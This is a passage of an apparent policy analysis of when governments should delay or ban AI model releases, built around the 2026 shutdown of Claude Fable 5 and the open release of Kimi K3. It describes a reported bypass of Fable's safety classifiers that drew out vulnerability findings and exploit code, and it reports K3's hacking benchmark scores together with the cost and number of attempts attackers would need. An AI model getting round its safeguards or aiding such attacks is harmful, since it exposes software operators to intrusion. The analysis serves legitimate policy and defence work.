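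Axios reported that critics have accused Anthropic of trying to shield its closed models from competition, which Amodei denies. Commey's analysis suggests some suspicion of both sides. A company that sells access to a closed model profits from restrictions on open models whether or not they make anyone safer, while a company that gains users or sells hardware through open models does not bear the harm from their misuse. This is a reason not to let either side decide how strong the evidence must be to stop a release.

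Much of the disagreement disappears if the standard of evidence depends on what the government wants to do. If delaying a release loses 1 unit of benefit a year, a two-week pause loses about 0.04 units. In the first example, where learning that a model is dangerous was worth 1.8 units on average, a two-week test would be worthwhile if it caught just over 2% of dangerous models and raised no false alarms, so a suspicion is enough to justify one. An indefinite ban gives up all the benefits of the model if it is harmless, so it needs both a failed test and good reason to think that no equivalent model is about to appear. American courts may require stronger evidence than this because of the free-speech rules on prior restraint.

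### Preparing defences instead

A government can also use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to make that capability less dangerous. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between the best closed models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences.

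Toner thinks it is a mistake to try to prevent a capability from ever spreading, because of the same falling costs that weaken limits on training. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world where building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

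Her examples of defences include helping operators of power grids and other vital systems rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She also supports lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and temporarily delaying open releases, so she and Amodei differ less than her title suggests. She admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast.

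Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, is a large practical attempt to use such a buffer. Anthropic announced that it had extended access to Claude Mythos Preview beyond its first partners to more than 40 organisations that maintain important software, and had committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. Over the next few months, the company scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic reported in its first update that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual.

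Finding flaws proved much easier than fixing them. By 22 May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, but only 97 (6%) had known fixes. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier criticised this low rate and Anthropic's refusal to release details. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Businesses did better with their own code, where the same article says a related Anthropic product led to 2,100 fixes in its first three weeks. Partners also began using the model to write fixes, and Anthropic was discussing how to do more of this for open-source projects.

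Commey gives a formula for the chance that such a head start works. If defenders put protection in place at rate μ per year, attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the public release comes after T years, the chance that the defenders finish first is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T)).

Commey's illustrative values are 2.5 for μ, which means the defence takes about five months on average, and 0.95 for λ. With these values, a head start of four months succeeds about half the time and one of seven months 63% of the time. If the defence takes two years on average, the chances fall to 13% and 20%. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a gap of four to seven months for hacking, which may therefore be long enough for a well-organised software company. The same gap is far too short for vaccines, where Amodei expects the work to take years.

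Unlike stopping a release, preparation works against every developer's model. In the example where a rival publishes after three months, delaying the first model avoids 0.5 units of harm. If defenders could instead spend those three months on measures that halve the harm from then on, they would avoid half of the remaining 1.5 units, or 0.75, even if nobody delayed a release. Preparation is the better choice when several developers are close together and the repair is quick, as with many software flaws.

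Stopping the release is better when one developer is well ahead, the harm could come quickly and no defence will be ready in time. The clearest case is a model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus. Even then, the delay has to be used to build defences, such as more vaccine factories or DNA screening that covers every supplier. Tse and colleagues account for such defences in their threshold for release, which rises as society becomes better able to withstand an attack. On that view, a government could be right to stop a model's release one year and allow it later, once the defences exist.

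## Two tests from summer 2026: Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

In the summer of 2026 the American government acted against two powerful models within six weeks. In June it got Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline a little over three days after launch. In July senior officials threatened Moonshot AI with sanctions over Kimi K3, but the company published the weights on schedule. Anthropic had kept its weights private, which explains part of the difference in outcome. The companies also operated in different countries, and officials wanted different things from them.

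### Fable 5: from launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched two versions of one model on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 was released to everyone with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that appear to seek or give help with hacking.

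The government knew about the launch beforehand, according to two accounts from Anthropic's side. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified officials several times and that they had not objected. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld, a Reuters reporter, that officials had approved the launch.

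On Thursday 11 June, two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that his researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. He mentioned it during a call about something else. Fortune (2026) reports that the officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

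Sources disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. Digital Today, citing Politico, reports that the government first asked for a voluntary takedown within 24 hours and that Anthropic refused. These accounts could all be true if the 90-minute demand followed a milder request, but each side has an incentive to make the other look unreasonable.

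At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this included the company's own foreign employees. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would get hold of the models. According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, the department also threatened prosecution. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

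The worldwide shutdown was deliberate. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that when Amodei called Lutnick that night and pointed out that the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The Commerce Department regularly uses such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. The letter was also quick to issue. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that such letters do not need other departments' approval (S&P Global, 2026).

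Officials went from the first warning to a shutdown in little more than a day, and Anthropic carried out the order in under five hours. That left little time to check the evidence. The Amazon report described prompts that got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with less capable models, several found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

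Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders supported it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, thought the response was far out of proportion to the report's contents, and more than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether open-weight models still in public use had the same ability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). Kessler maintained that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and the US official told Axios that government testers had rejected Anthropic's first fixes as inadequate.

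Anthropic's engineers worked with government specialists for almost three weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day.

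If the order was a mistake, the government could correct it, but it still did some harm. Anthropic had offered Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that foreign customers learned from the shutdown not to depend on American AI and came to find open-weight models more attractive.

### If Fable's weights had been public

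The shutdown worked because users could reach the model only through servers run by Anthropic or by cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An order to one American company was enough to cut off every user.

If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June instead, anyone who wanted them would have had more than three days to download them by the evening of 12 June. That is long enough to download a model the size of Kimi K3 about 20 times over a single gigabit line. People had re-uploaded copies of Microsoft's WizardLM-2 within about a day. Officials could not have prevented such copying by acting faster, because Jassy's warning came two days after the launch.

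If Fable's weights had been published, Anthropic's repair would have failed too, because people running the weights themselves could have left out the new classifier. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so anyone with suitable hardware would have had something close to Mythos 5 without needing Amazon's trick.

An order on 12 June could still have made American cloud companies stop hosting the model. But Lutnick was worried about attacks by foreign intelligence services, which are among the users best able to run it without a commercial host.

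The comparison is somewhat artificial, because Anthropic treated the model as too dangerous to offer without safeguards and was very unlikely to publish its weights. Before launch, testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards, but that testing would have been little help in judging an open release.

### The eleven days before Kimi K3's weights

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on Thursday 16 July and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* reported that developers in a blind test preferred its web-page code to code from Fable 5 and every other leading American model. On Friday David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, called this concerning and blamed American regulation, including a recent push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Axios' *Kimi K3's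 performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* pointed out that American regulators had no direct control over a Chinese laboratory's release.

By Monday 20 July some officials were trying to revive restrictions that their colleagues had blocked in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four of them:

- putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that restricts American companies from dealing with the firms on it;
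- an official warning about the security of Chinese models;
- an order making American companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and pay for any breach;
- rules against Chinese models under the department's powers to protect supply chains.

All four would mainly have affected whether Americans used the model or did business with its developer, and none would have stopped an employee in Beijing from uploading the files.

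On Tuesday Bessent said on television that the administration supported open-source models but could sanction foreign companies that stole from American ones, according to MeriTalk. The same day, Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the work of its top laboratories.

On Wednesday 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot itself, writing that the government had information that the company had distilled Fable to develop K3 and had built a platform for switching between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes his post. Bessent added that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation on an industrial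 scale. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that by Thursday a White House official was also accusing the company of using banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed.

Later on Thursday, the British and American testing institutes published their joint assessment of K3's hacking ability. On Friday, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that some Chinese companies seemed certain to be put on the Entity List. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation and replied that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (德正, 2026, Deutsche Welle). Moonshot attributed K3's performance to its own changes to the model's architecture, and published the weights on Monday 27 July.

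### A threat about distillation

These public threats concerned how Moonshot had built the model. Kratsios and Bessent did not make them conditional on publication, and both spoke in favour of open models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this distinction could let the administration punish Chinese companies without restricting open weights in general.

The threat therefore gave Moonshot little reason to keep the files private. Suppose the company saw a 30% chance of sanctions that would cost it $500 million. If the sanctions were for distillation, the expected cost was $150 million whether or not it published, so only an extra risk caused by publishing could have deterred it. Publishing might even have reduced the risk, since American companies that had begun to use the weights would have had a reason to lobby against sanctions on their supplier.

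Moonshot also had reasons to doubt that sanctions would come. In June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). By mid-July the Commerce Department had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

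The accusation is hard to judge from outside. The public had access to Fable for only about 18 days before K3 launched, three in June and 15 in July. Moonshot could have collected a lot of training material in that time, but probably not enough to explain the whole model. Uren cites Dean Ball of OpenAI and the researcher Nathan Lambert, who both think distillation mattered less than officials suggested. If the accusation is true, though, it shows a limit of the June shutdown, because Moonshot would have kept any answers it had already collected.

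### Whether the test results justified stopping K3

UK AISI and CAISI ran two tests, ExploitBench and The Last Ones. Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives a flaw and tries to build an attack from it, earning credit for intermediate steps such as crashing the program or gaining control of its memory. The last step is a full exploit, in which the model runs code of its choice on the target. The Last Ones is the simulated company network that AISI had used to test GLM-5.2.

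| | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Full exploits | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the two best |
| Safeguards during the tests | In place, but did not stop offensive work | Switched off by the testers |

K3 was clearly weaker than the best closed models but clearly stronger than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking in June. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and scored 24% on ExploitBench, where K3 scored 32%.

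The samples are small, so the true success rates could differ a lot from the observed ones. If the 41 flaws are typical, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. One complete attack in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%.

A success rate of 10% could be enough for criminals, because they can try many networks and don't have to break into a particular one at the first attempt. If the attempts were independent, seven would give them a slightly better than even chance of at least one success, and 22 would give them a 90% chance. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost about $1,200 at the rough price of $12 per million that Axios gave at launch. Real networks may be harder to break into, partly because the simulated one contained a deliberate way in. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small,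 poorly defended company networks by itself once it had initial access.

The safeguards, listed in the last row of the table, matter as much as the scores. The testers had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and ordinary customers cannot do that. K3 attempted the attacks with its safeguards in place. It could therefore have been more useful to a criminal without special access, even though it was the weaker model.

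There were still good arguments against stopping the release. Anyone could already use K3 through Moonshot's servers, so keeping the weights private would not have cut off access to its capabilities. It would have let Moonshot ban abusive customers and add better safeguards, but that helps only if the company does so. Banning K3 alone would also have gained little time, because Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August and published its weights two weeks later. If K3's harm built up evenly over a year and an equivalent model appeared after six weeks, blocking K3 would have prevented only about 12% of that harm. In July, officials could not have known when an equivalent model would appear, but they knew several Chinese laboratories were close to one another in capability.

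The results therefore do not seem strong enough to justify an indefinite ban. They were strong enough to justify a pause of a few weeks to finish the testing, but nobody had the power to order one. The assessment covered only hacking, and Moonshot's hosting arrangements had limited those tests. AISI had said it planned to run its usual hacking tests on K3 once the weights were public. It would then learn much more about the model, but too late to affect the decision to publish.

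### What happened to Moonshot and to the copies

US officials were still debating what to do when the files appeared. On 5 August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the administration's new review framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release, and that its policy on Chinese open models was far from settled. Sanctions and Entity List restrictions were only possibilities.

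The Decoder relays a New York Times report that administration officials had considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and even a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, they turned instead to making American models more competitive.

The November rule on overseas computing may delay Moonshot's next major model, but it does not affect the files of K3 or K3.1 Pro, which the company had already published. An Entity List designation could have cut Moonshot off from American chips, software and cloud services, as Deutsche Welle noted, but everyone who had downloaded K3 would still have had it.

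A cloud ban might have come closest to reducing K3's use if it had covered the model itself as well as business with Moonshot. American companies would then have had to stop running K3 for customers, but people could still have run private copies or used foreign hosts.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | Fable 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Weights stayed private | Weights public after 11 days |
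| Jurisdiction | American company | Chinese company |
| Time | A shutdown was possible on any day | 11 days, four of them after the assessment |
| Will | Officials demanded a shutdown | Officials threatened penalties for distillation |

How willing the American government was to intervene seems to explain most of what happened before 27 July. It did not publicly order or ask Moonshot to hold back the weights, so K3's release does not show that a Chinese company would defy such a demand. Officials may not have thought K3 dangerous enough to justify one. In June an administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. K3 also fell short of the leading American models in the July assessment. By that standard, the government might have allowed K3's release even if Moonshot had been American.

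It is less clear why officials were so determined in June. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) recounts the earlier dispute in which Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Some observers saw the order as another punishment. But Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the administration also extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which suggests a wider concern about powerful models.

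If officials had wanted to stop the release of K3's weights, jurisdiction would have been the next obstacle. An American developer would have received a letter like Anthropic's, which took effect within hours. To stop Moonshot, officials would have had to persuade Beijing, with only four days to do so after the assessment. The Chinese government was reportedly considering limits of its own that week, but it did not stop Moonshot.

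If Moonshot had kept K3 on its own servers, China could have switched it off at any time, though the United States still could not have. After 27 July neither government could. Timing mattered much less for Fable because Anthropic hosted it. The US government knew about the model before launch and missed the alleged weakness, but could still shut it down afterwards.

All four conditions differed between the two cases, so comparing them cannot show how much each condition contributed. The outcomes also don't show which decision was safer. Anthropic knew of no harm from the bypass in Amazon's report, so the shutdown may have prevented nothing, and misuse of K3 on private machines could go unnoticed for a long time. It would be more informative if an American company announced that it would publish the weights of a model as capable as Mythos 5. Officials would have authority over the company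 and, judging by their actions in June, would probably use it, but they would have to act before the upload.
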